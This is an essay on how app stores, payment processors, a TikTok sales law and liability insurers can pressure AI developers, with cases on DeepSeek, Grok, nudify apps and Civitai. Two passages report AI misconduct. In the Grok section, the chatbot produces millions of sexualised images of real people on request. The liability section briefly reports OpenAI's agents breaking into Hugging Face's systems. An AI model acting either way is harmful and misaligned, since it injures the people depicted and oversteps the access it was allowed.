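The Chinese developer DeepSeek stores its users' chats and uploaded files on servers in China. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company transfer personal data out of the EU only if the data remains protected to a similar standard. Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, concluded that DeepSeek hadn't shown this, partly because Chinese authorities have extensive rights to data that Chinese companies hold.

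A company deals mainly with the data regulator of the country where it has its European headquarters. DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU, so any national or regional regulator could take up the case. The usual penalty is a fine, and heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* notes that blocking an app would have been new. But a German regulator would probably struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European office. Apple and Google, which have subsidiaries in Ireland, were much easier to reach.

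On 6 May 2025 Kamp asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop the transfers, or make them lawful. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June, after coordinating with the commissioners of three other German states, Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). She used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The article lets anyone report illegal content and requires the platform to decide how to respond.

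An Article 16 report doesn't oblige a store to remove anything, but the store can lose its legal protection from liability for the reported content. That can happen only if a careful company could see that the content was illegal without a detailed legal examination, and DeepSeek's case seems to need one. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises law professor Theodore Christakis's argument that Kamp cited the wrong violation. Under the European data regulators' guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from users in the EU isn't making a "transfer", though it may be breaking other parts of the GDPR.

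Christakis also objects that Kamp's report made two private companies judge a complex privacy dispute. He would involve the stores only as a last resort, against foreign companies that refuse to cooperate, and would use a binding order under Article 9 of the DSA, which the companies could challenge in court. An order would also have served Kamp's purpose better, since it is harder for a store to ignore than a report.

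Google said in August that it didn't intend to remove the app, while Apple had not replied, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Both had refused by the time of the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. Kamp planned to complain to the stores under Article 20 of the DSA and, if that failed, to seek out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21. The DSA offers the same procedures to an ordinary user whose report a platform has rejected.

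### The same app in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had more success with DeepSeek a few months earlier, and it did not need the stores to agree. The commission began a review in January 2025. DeepSeek appointed a representative in the country on 10 February, then admitted having paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. The commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app while it fixed the problems. DeepSeek accepted, and the app left both stores on 15 February, The Asia Business Daily reported.

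Existing users kept the app, and anyone could still use DeepSeek on a computer. *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (Associated Press, via PBS, 2025) cites an estimate of 1.2 million smartphone users in the country in late January. The commission could only advise them to delete the app or avoid entering personal information.

The commission's inspection found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Volcano, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner ByteDance, without getting consent for transfers abroad. Downloads resumed on 28 April. By then, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*, DeepSeek had published a Korean privacy policy, listed the companies that received data and let users opt out of having their data used for training. The commission had not yet been able to confirm that Volcano had deleted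 the prompts it already held.

It is unclear why DeepSeek cooperated in Seoul but refused in Berlin. DeepSeek could meet the Korean commission's terms for returning to the app stores by adopting a new privacy policy and making some changes to its software. Kamp's main demand was harder to meet, because no privacy policy can limit the Chinese government's access to data in China.

DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores on 29 January 2025, a day after the country's privacy regulator sent the company questions. The regulator's head, Pasquale Stanzione, told ANSA (2025) that he didn't know whether his office had caused this. A removal can look like a regulator's success even when the developer or the store acted for its own reasons.

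### Apple's private warning to Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Grok's developer, xAI, owned X at the time and also offered Grok as a separate app.

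Regulators reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 12 January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act. California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI two days later, and the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.

On 9 January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Wyden's office, quotes their letter, which argued that inaction would undermine the companies' claim that their stores are safer than downloading apps directly. Apple and Google have made that claim in court to defend their control over phones, so they had reason to care about the argument. Campaign groups including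 UltraViolet, a feminist organisation, sent similar letters the following week.

Apple said very little in public, but it was already pressing xAI. It later described its actions to the senators in a letter that NBC News obtained in April. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple had found both X and Grok in violation of its guidelines. Apple then reviewed new versions and decided that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok had not. It rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app unless xAI changed it further, according to the letter as quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026). Apple approved a later submission, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

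Apple's threat to remove Grok from the App Store is the best evidence so far that an app store can make a large AI developer change a product. The sequence fits responsive regulation well, with a finding, a chance to repair, a rejection, an explicit threat and a return to normal. But xAI was also facing regulators on three continents, so nobody can say how much of the change Apple caused. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) describes a confusing series of new restrictions on Grok, some of which users could easily bypass.

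The secrecy also had a drawback. Other developers could see that Grok had produced millions of abusive images and was still in the store, but for three months they had no way of knowing that Apple had threatened it.

In December, UltraViolet's campaign director called on state attorneys general to act against the app stores themselves (Sherman, 2026, *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*). Virginia and Oregon had just sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over sexualised images that Grok made, and Grok was still in the App Store.

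### San Francisco's letters about 13 apps

Many smaller apps, often called "nudify" apps, charge for the same abuse. A study from Cornell and Georgetown found 420 face-swap apps in the two stores and tested 155 of them. About 70% let the researchers put a face onto a nude image, and none advertised itself as a nudify app.

On 16 July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent letters demanding that Apple remove eight AI nudify apps and that Google remove five. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026) reports that he accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal pornography because they hosted the apps, processed the payments and kept a share. He gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply and threatened penalties of at least $25,000 per violation. He also wanted them to stop processing payments for the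 developers and to check regularly for replacement apps.

Within two days Google said it had removed all five apps. Apple had removed three and was closing their developers' accounts, and it had told four other developers to fix their apps or have them removed. San Francisco got a faster response than Berlin, probably for two reasons. Chiu accused the stores themselves of breaking the law, whereas Kamp accused only DeepSeek. Both stores also already banned pornography and abusive sexual content, so Chiu was asking them to enforce their own rules.

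The potential fine can't have worried either company much. If a court counted each app as one violation, the minimum penalty for all 13 would be $325,000, and Chiu thought the companies had probably earned millions from their share of sales. The penalty would be far higher if a court counted each sale as a violation. Still, having to defend these particular apps in front of a judge was probably a worse prospect than the fine.

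### The October test and the concealed apps

The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, tested the stores again a few months later. It created four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two with Apple and two with Google, and turned on parental controls on one account from each company. The researchers searched for 14 terms, from "undress" to "AI photo editor", and downloaded the first 15 apps in each set of results. They then uploaded AI-generated photos of fictional women and asked each app to undress the women or swap their faces onto naked bodies.

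Neither store returned results for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" or "deepfake", and Apple also blocked "AI NSFW" (not safe for work). Ordinary terms such as "face swap" still led to apps that worked. In all, the test accounts could get 135 such apps, with or without parental controls, and both stores showed advertisements for more of them to the boy.

AppMagic, a mobile analytics firm, estimated that the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue worldwide. That revenue is the apps' own, though Sherman describes it as Apple's and Google's. At commissions of 15% to 30%, the stores' share would be roughly $600 million to $1.2 billion. The group's two earlier investigations in 2026 had found about 100 apps with an estimated 480 million downloads and $120 million in revenue. The much larger October totals suggest that its new list included some very popular photo and video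 editors, so much of the revenue probably came from people who never used the apps to undress anyone.

Three days after the group asked it for comment, Apple banned apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rule against hidden features. Google said it had suspended apps that broke its rules and restricted related searches. But the apps the stores removed kept working on the test phones, so removal protected only people who hadn't downloaded them yet.

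In early November *Wired* reported on a network of more than 400 apps that looked mundane but concealed tools for making sexual deepfakes. Developers can show reviewers a harmless photo editor and hide the abusive feature behind a paywall, or switch it on from their own servers after approval. To catch such apps, a reviewer has to pay for them, upload a photo and ask for the forbidden image, as the Tech Transparency Project did, and then repeat the test later.

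The EU has since banned these systems through a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act. The ban, which also covers AI-generated sexual images of children, took effect in December, according to the European Commission's "AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying". Companies that break one of the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover, whichever is higher, compared with 3% for breaking the duties on general-purpose models.

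The ban should make a report under Article 16 of the DSA much more effective. A store needed a specialist in data law to decide whether DeepSeek's app was illegal, but a screenshot may be enough to judge an app that digitally undresses people. The ban doesn't help a store find a hidden feature, however, and it is too new to have an enforcement record.

### Why small apps disappeared and Grok stayed

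Apple says it removes developers who add nudify features after review, a practice it calls "bait-and-switch". Grok's image tools, by contrast, were openly available, and xAI kept submitting changes until Apple was satisfied. Google says it investigates and acts when it detects a violation or someone reports one.

Apple didn't remove every small app San Francisco named, and it gave the four developers it warned the same kind of chance it gave xAI. A general chatbot can also remain useful without one feature, while some face-swap apps have little else to sell.

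But Apple has removed large apps before. In November 2018 it removed Tumblr, a popular blogging platform, after child sexual abuse images got past the company's filters. Within three weeks Tumblr announced a ban on almost all adult content, and the app returned in December. In August 2020 Epic Games began taking payments directly in its video game Fortnite, avoiding Apple's commission, and Apple removed the game within hours. The three senators complained that both stores had also been quick to remove apps such as ICEBlock, which let people report sightings of immigration officers.

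A large audience doesn't always protect an app, but it makes removing it riskier for the store. Hardly anyone would notice the loss of an obscure face-swap app, whereas removing Grok would have angered its users and its owner, who had influence in Washington. xAI had also been suing Apple since August 2025, alleging that it favoured OpenAI's ChatGPT in the App Store, and a removal would have given xAI's lawyers another complaint. Google had a similar difficulty because its own Gemini competes with Grok. There is no evidence that either company spared Grok for these reasons, but these concerns would have made a private warning more attractive than removal.

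A regulator dealing with a large developer may therefore do better to ask the store to require a specific change that the regulator can check. Apple could reject an update to Grok and lose almost nothing. If the regulator had also tested the next version and published the result, Apple would have found it harder to accept a partial fix.

### TikTok and the fine of $5,000 per user

Congress has shown how to give stores a duty they can't easily ignore. A 2024 law forbade app stores and internet hosting companies to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, sold its control of the American business. The maximum penalty *F* depends on the number of American users *U* who reached, kept or updated the app because of a company's violation:

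$$F = \$5{,}000 \times U.$$

TikTok had about 170 million American users. A company that served all of them illegally could owe $850 billion, roughly twice Apple's annual revenue.

The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok stopped working in the United States the following evening, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. But President-elect Donald Trump promised that the companies helping TikTok would face no liability, and its hosting companies restored the service on 19 January. The next day he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days.

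Apple and Google waited longer. Even a 1% chance of an $850 billion fine is an expected loss of $8.5 billion, far more than either could earn from TikTok in a few months. A later administration might also sue over violations that Trump had ignored. The stores restored TikTok only on 13 February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them in writing that they would not be liable. In later letters, Bondi also said the Justice Department was giving up its claims against the companies.

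Trump, who wanted to spare TikTok, extended the delay several times, until the app's American business passed to a new joint venture in January 2026. The government never fined a store or a hosting company. Still, for a few weeks the law had made both stores drop one of the most popular apps in the country, which neither Kamp nor the senators could do. It stopped working when the companies no longer believed that anyone would enforce it.

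### Civitai loses its card payments

Payment companies can put pressure on businesses that don't use an app store. A website that accepts cards needs a payment processor, which connects it to a bank in the Visa or Mastercard network. The networks can penalise the bank if a merchant breaks their rules, so the bank and the processor may drop a risky merchant without an order from a regulator. Payment companies also give up less revenue by dropping a merchant than an app store would. On sales of $1 million, a store's commission would be $150,000 to $300,000, while a processor charging 3% would collect $30,000 and pass much of that on.

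Civitai is an American website where people share image-generating models. The news site 404 Media had repeatedly shown that people used these models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. According to Civitai (2025), its payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments.

Civitai tried to satisfy its payment processor with partial concessions. In spring 2025 it banned several kinds of extreme content and made models of real people harder to find and impossible to earn money from, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*. The processor still cut the site off on 22 May, a day earlier than Civitai had expected. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai blamed payment companies' policy of treating AI platforms with adult content as high-risk, even when the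 content is legal.

The same week, Civitai banned every model and image that depicted a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called this a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment companies, though it also cited the Take It Down Act, a new American law against publishing intimate images without consent. The ban went well beyond what that law required, covering innocent pictures too, including fan art of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford.

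In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper makers of non-consensual pornography, at least for a while. Another site, Tensor.Art, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Hugging Face is much larger and has many other sources of income, so a threat to its card payments would put less pressure on it.

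Civitai's concessions did not bring card payments back to its main site. The number of people buying Buzz, the credits that users spend on generating images, fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October the company turned Civitai Green, previously a filtered view of the main site, into a separate platform without sexual content, where customers could pay by card. The main site kept its adult content and relied on other payment methods, such as cryptocurrency and gift cards.

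The payment companies got Civitai to change its rules, but they lost much of their influence over the main site because they had already withdrawn their services from it. Civitai announced that it had stopped asking for permission and would build a decentralised system that no payment company or government could shut down. If a processor had restored card payments after Civitai banned depictions of real people, it could have threatened to withdraw them again later.

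Some public officials have tried to direct this kind of pressure. Sherman notes that in August 2025, 47 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to technology and financial companies, urging them to act against non-consensual sexual images. Financial companies already have commercial reasons to avoid merchants who sell such images, and most of those merchants are small.

OpenAI also depends on cards, since millions of people use them to pay for ChatGPT every month, but it would be a much harder target. In September 2025 it launched a way to buy goods inside ChatGPT, built with the payment processor Stripe. Visa and Mastercard have been developing systems that let AI agents pay for things. All three companies expect AI developers to bring them a lot of new business, and they are unlikely to risk it over a regulator's complaint that a safety report was late.

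## Insurers

A liability insurer pays the compensation its customers owe to other people, so it may lose millions when a customer's AI product injures someone, while the store that distributed the product and the company that processed the payments may lose nothing. Insurers therefore have a financial reason to make their customers more careful, even if no regulator asks them to.

In some industries, an insurer's refusal can stop a business from operating. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recalls that in 2012 the United States sharply reduced Iran's oil exports by cutting off insurance for tankers. Tankers can't dock without insurance, but OpenAI can release a model without it, so insurers have much less power over OpenAI.

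### How an insurer can regulate

Suppose a start-up sells an AI agent that answers patients' questions for clinics, and wants insurance in case bad advice harms someone. The insurer can influence the start-up in five steps:

1. It assesses the risk. It asks how many patients use the agent and what has gone wrong before, and it may hire experts to try to make the agent give dangerous advice.
2. It sets a price, the premium, which is higher for a riskier agent.
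3. It attaches safety conditions, for example that a nurse must approve any advice about doses.
4. It inspects during the year to check that a nurse really does.
5. If the start-up ignores the conditions, it refuses to pay a claim or to renew the policy.

Insurers have promoted safety in older industries. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how fire insurers encouraged brick building in eighteenth-century Philadelphia and how car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. Trout has an interest in the argument because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance.

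An insurer can also adjust its pressure in small steps. It can raise the premium, make the customer pay more of each claim, or lower the maximum it will pay. But policies usually run for a year, so it can make most changes only at renewal.

### A safety measure that pays for itself

If the start-up has a 2% chance each year of causing harm for which it would owe $50 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year. The insurer adds 40% for expenses, profit and the capital it has to hold in reserve, so the premium is $1.4 million.

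Independent testing would cost $300,000 a year and cut the chance of harm from 2% to 1%. Write *k* for the insurer's markup, *p₀* and *p₁* for the chance of harm before and after testing, and *L* for the loss. If the insurer takes the testing into account, the premium falls by

$$(1+k)(p_0-p_1)L = 1.4 \times 0.01 \times 50{,}000{,}000 = 700{,}000 \text{ dollars}.$$

The testing pays for itself with $400,000 to spare. But that result depends on how the insurer sets its prices, on the start-up's own wealth, and on how often victims get compensation:

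| The start-up's position | Yearly saving from testing | Worth $300,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, able to pay $50 million | $500,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, with only $10 million to lose | $100,000 | No |
| Insured, with a premium that reflects testing | $700,000 | Yes |
| Insured, with a premium based only on revenue | Nothing | No |
| Insured, with a premium that reflects testing, but only one harm in five leads to a claim | $140,000 | No |

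Insurance does the most good for a start-up that has only $10 million and would otherwise skip the testing. But that start-up's own expected loss is $200,000 a year, so it has little reason to buy a $1.4 million policy unless a law or a customer requires it.

### Why insurance depends on liability

An insurer has a financial reason to prevent harm only if it may have to pay for it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments for California's advisers on AI policy, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. SB 53 does little to create liability. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), insurance-law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity-policy scholar Josephine Wolff point out that, unlike the vetoed SB 1047, the Act doesn't focus on making companies liable for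 harm their systems cause.

Insurers have particularly little reason to press AI firms to meet reporting duties. Private citizens can't sue under New York's RAISE Act, so a late incident report produces no claim for an insurer to pay. California law forbids insurers from covering the civil penalties in a case like Attorney General Bonta's against OpenAI. Insurers have more reason to care about conduct that leads to private lawsuits, such as copyright infringement or a chatbot's harmful advice.

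Even a victim with an obvious grievance may struggle to get compensated. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of compute for community defences. Allen reports that OpenAI hadn't agreed by September.

When the harm is enormous, liability is limited by what the firm can pay, as fines are in Coffee's deterrence trap. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, as a remedy.

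### The dispute over regulation by insurance

In a 2012 article, "Outsourcing Regulation", the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can do much of what regulators and courts do, including setting standards, monitoring behaviour and verifying harm. They gave examples of insurers that enforced private safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research.

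Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz replied in 2022 with "The Limits of Regulation by Insurance". They described insurers who charged too little to win business, failed to coordinate with one another, and encouraged customers to hide information. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, draws on both sets of cases and concludes that nobody seriously disputes that insurers sometimes reduce harm. The disagreement is about how often they do so and under what conditions.

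Insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay. A wealthy firm that would have paid for testing while uninsured may stop once it has a policy priced only on revenue. The insurer's inspections and conditions reduce risk overall only if they more than offset this loss of care.

Competition makes it harder for insurers to demand expensive tests, because the customer may move to a rival that only asks it to fill in a form, much as a developer may leave a strict cloud provider for a lenient one. Trout thinks insurers can do most about catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. Buyers already punish a company whose product fails them, but they may never notice the risk it imposes on everyone else.

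### The cyber insurance record

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from data breaches and hacking, is the closest recent test. A California law passed in 2002 required companies to report breaches of personal data, and victims then began to sue. Insurers sold policies to cover the legal costs. By 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security was asking experts how to expand the market, hoping that insurers would discover which security measures worked and reward companies for using them.

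Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the cyber insurance market grew but mostly didn't improve security. Insurers sent long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if it had left it off for some old accounts. Few insurers paid for the technical inspection that would have found this. Most priced policies by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid the same premium.

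Insurers also had poor data. Companies often kept incidents quiet, and hackers changed their methods, so past claims were a weak guide to future ones. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who raised prices sharply. Insurers sometimes provided lawyers who stopped forensic investigators from sharing findings with the hacked company, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. This reduced legal costs, but the company learned less about how to prevent the next attack.

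Others judge the same market more favourably. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI policy website, credits insurers' questionnaires and discounts with improving security at countless companies. Trout acknowledges many of the early failures but says insurers have begun to correct them. Some insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, partly using data from cloud providers, and insurers have agreed to require controls such as multi-factor authentication. Trout adds that even a crude premium rises as a company does more business, which discourages some risky activity.

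Neither Trout's reply nor Schwarcz and Wolff's article compares breaches at insured companies with breaches at similar uninsured ones. Still, Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger argument for most of the market's history, since a price based on revenue can't reward better security. Trout's recent examples suggest that insurers can improve, but they took about 20 years to do so.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the pattern seen in cyber insurance, because loss data soon goes out of date and few insurers have the expertise to assess an AI system. Having fewer customers may help insurers of frontier developers. A cyber insurer with thousands of small customers can't afford to examine each one closely, but an insurer with perhaps half a dozen frontier developers as customers could afford to place engineers at each one, if the developers allowed it.

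### How far the exclusions have spread

Until recently most business policies didn't mention AI, so they often covered AI losses by default. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) lists three:

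| ISO form | What the insurer no longer covers if generative AI caused it |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and managers of employee benefits. It removes cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Allen objects that a plaintiff could leave the defendant without insurance merely by mentioning AI in a complaint.

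According to Allen, more than 60 groups of insurers had asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions by September, and regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. The groups include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. But AIG has no current plans to apply its exclusion, and Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Rosanes (2026) reported in September, in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, that most insurers' policies still did not address AI.

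A business that uses AI may therefore still have some cover under its ordinary policies. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) gives the example of employment insurance, which may cover discrimination by an AI hiring tool. Allen reproduces a chart of 14 AI risks against eight types of policy, in which 90 of the 112 combinations count as excluded. This overstates the gap in cover, because a company needs only one policy that covers a given risk, and employment insurance, for example, isn't meant to cover patent disputes.

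### Policies that come with tests

A few insurers set safety conditions. AIUC requires customers to pass an audit against AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, with outside evaluations every quarter, and offers up to $50 million of cover. Its customers include ElevenLabs, which develops AI voices. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and AIUC's founders, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, compares this approach to the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia.

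The German reinsurer Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the model does worse. Beazley, a British insurer, asks customers detailed questions about how they manage AI before covering them. These checks closely resemble the five steps. AIUC's customers have a commercial reason to accept them, because a certificate and an insurance policy can reassure corporate buyers.

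The policies are still small. Armilla, another specialist, offers up to $25 million. AXA XL's generative-AI cover protects companies that develop or run their own models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. A young developer that needs to reassure customers may accept an audit in return for $50 million of cover, but OpenAI has little reason to change its safety practices for that amount.

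### Why exclusion is mostly a retreat

The ISO and Berkley exclusions don't offer to restore cover to companies that meet a safety standard, so a hospital that tests its AI carefully loses the same cover as one that doesn't test it at all. Some observers still hope that losing cover will make companies safer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* suggests that stronger safety standards could reassure insurers who would otherwise leave. That could happen if insurers offered to restore cover to companies that met a standard.

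Users also bear most of the cost. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and Anthropic and other developers have comparable terms. If a business pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and a faulty answer costs it $10 million, it can recover at most $200,000, or 2% of the loss. If its own insurance excludes such losses, it has to pay the rest itself.

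Users could pass on some of the pressure by buying less AI or demanding better terms. But Allen reports that even large companies accept terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because they have so few developers to choose from.

By excluding AI risks from coverage, insurers limit their own exposure but put little pressure on the developer. They could apply more by using the threat of exclusion to require specific tests, as AIUC in effect does.

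### How OpenAI and Anthropic cover their own losses

Frontier AI developers have some insurance, but little for their size. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon. That is about five days of OpenAI's revenue at its 2025 rate.

Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers also found in the company's October share prospectus that some of its promises to compensate others have no upper limit, and that insurance for its directors and officers was becoming more expensive. In the prospectus, Anthropic doubts that its insurance would be sufficient for a catastrophe and warns that there may be no single insurer with the capacity to cover one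 (Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

Insurers are reluctant to cover AI risks partly because thousands of businesses use the same few models. An insurer with 1,000 independent customers, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million claim, expects about 10 claims a year and would rarely receive more than 20. If all 1,000 depend on one model with a 1% annual chance of a serious fault, the expected number of claims is the same, but a fault would trigger all of them at once and the insurer would owe $1 billion.

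An insurer gains little leverage over a rich developer by threatening to withdraw coverage, because the developer can pay most losses itself. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before it went public. That would pay for the copyright settlement 87 times, although the company had also committed roughly $800 billion to compute. If Anthropic lost a policy as large as OpenAI's, it would have to put another 0.2% of the $131 billion at risk.

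Both companies have reportedly considered a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. Google, Meta and Microsoft have used captives for years. A captive can set money aside for large losses, but it is a poor regulator because its owner is the company it would have to discipline.

Directors' and officers' insurance may give insurers a little more influence, since it protects executives against claims made on them personally. If an insurer made that cover depend on an accurate incident log, the people who decide how a developer handles incidents would have a personal reason to keep one.

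### What developers want from liability law

In their contracts, the developers try to limit what they owe customers for most kinds of harm. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to compensate business customers who face intellectual property claims, perhaps because customers would otherwise hesitate to use the output. The promise doesn't cover death, injury, defamation or a cyberattack by an AI agent.

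Their public positions have differed more. In a July 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic asked California to drop most enforcement that would apply before any harm occurred and instead hold developers responsible if inadequate precautions led to a catastrophe. That would have given insurers a risk to price. OpenAI opposed the bill the next month, arguing mainly that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead of the states. Neither position committed the company to pay for harm that occurred despite reasonable precautions.

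### The CSIS proposals

Allen's paper, published in September 2026, aims to make insurance speed up the adoption of AI. He fears that businesses will treat an activity they can't insure as one they can't do. Fathom, a non-profit that developed one of the ideas he recommends, paid for the work. He makes four proposals:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run an anonymous database of AI incidents, and Congress would require reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
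- Federal and state officials would recommend how broad exclusions should be, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI.
- The federal government would prepare to share catastrophic losses above a level that the industry pays for itself.
- Governments would license independent verification organisations to test AI systems against safety standards.

The database would help most with regulation. Insurers could see which failures cause losses, and a regulator could learn about incidents that a developer's own report left out, if anonymity didn't hide too much. Schwarcz and Wolff, who expect little from insurers, also want mandatory reporting.

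Verification would address the main complaint about cyber insurance, that nobody checked the answers on the questionnaires. Connecticut has passed a law creating a voluntary pilot that will license up to five verifiers from July 2027. The House draft would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, but it would also require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier and have it return every six months.

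The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, much as banks chose the agencies that overrated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that verifiers would need a public licence, and that the Connecticut and Ohio plans bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. The share ban removes one conflict of interest, but verifiers would still want to be hired again. The Gujarat experiment suggests it would be better for the regulator to assign verifiers and pay them from a common fund.

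Another drawback of Ohio's bill is that a company that passes verification would be presumed not liable for harm of the kind tested. This rewards testing, but it also reduces the claims an insurer expects to pay, which gives the insurer less reason to keep monitoring the company.

A state could start with powers it already has. Allen suggests that California's elected insurance commissioner encourage insurers to offer lower premiums or restored cover for AI systems that pass a recognised test. An attorney general with weak sanctions could enrol the commissioner, who could then enrol insurers. Encouraging these offers would also be legally safer than pressing insurers to drop a particular customer, as a New York regulator allegedly did in *NRA v. Vullo*.

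### Making developers insure

Compulsory insurance would address the problem of a start-up that has only $10 million to lose, and it would stop a rich developer from going uninsured. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, has called for governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must.

Trout favours requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, and would bar them from doing so through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. The developers could form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together. Each would pay for the others' disasters and so have a reason to object to a reckless member. American insurance law would protect a mutual from some competition claims, but not if it arbitrarily shut a company out. With only a handful of members, though, a mutual might be lenient with all of them, and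 each would worry about showing its research to rivals.

No insurer offers enough cover for such a requirement. American law solved a similar problem for nuclear power in 1957 by dividing the losses into layers. Each operator buys private insurance, the operators together pay for losses above that, and the government backs both layers. A July 2026 report by AIUC and others, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, outlined a similar scheme for AI, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. A fund of that size could pay for an incident like the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, but not for the worst incidents that experts describe.

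Nuclear insurers also inspect plants and rate their safety. Allen notes, however, that reactors are at known sites, while businesses run the same AI model in thousands of places and may all be harmed at once. An AI insurer would probably have to inspect the developer instead of the places where people use its models.

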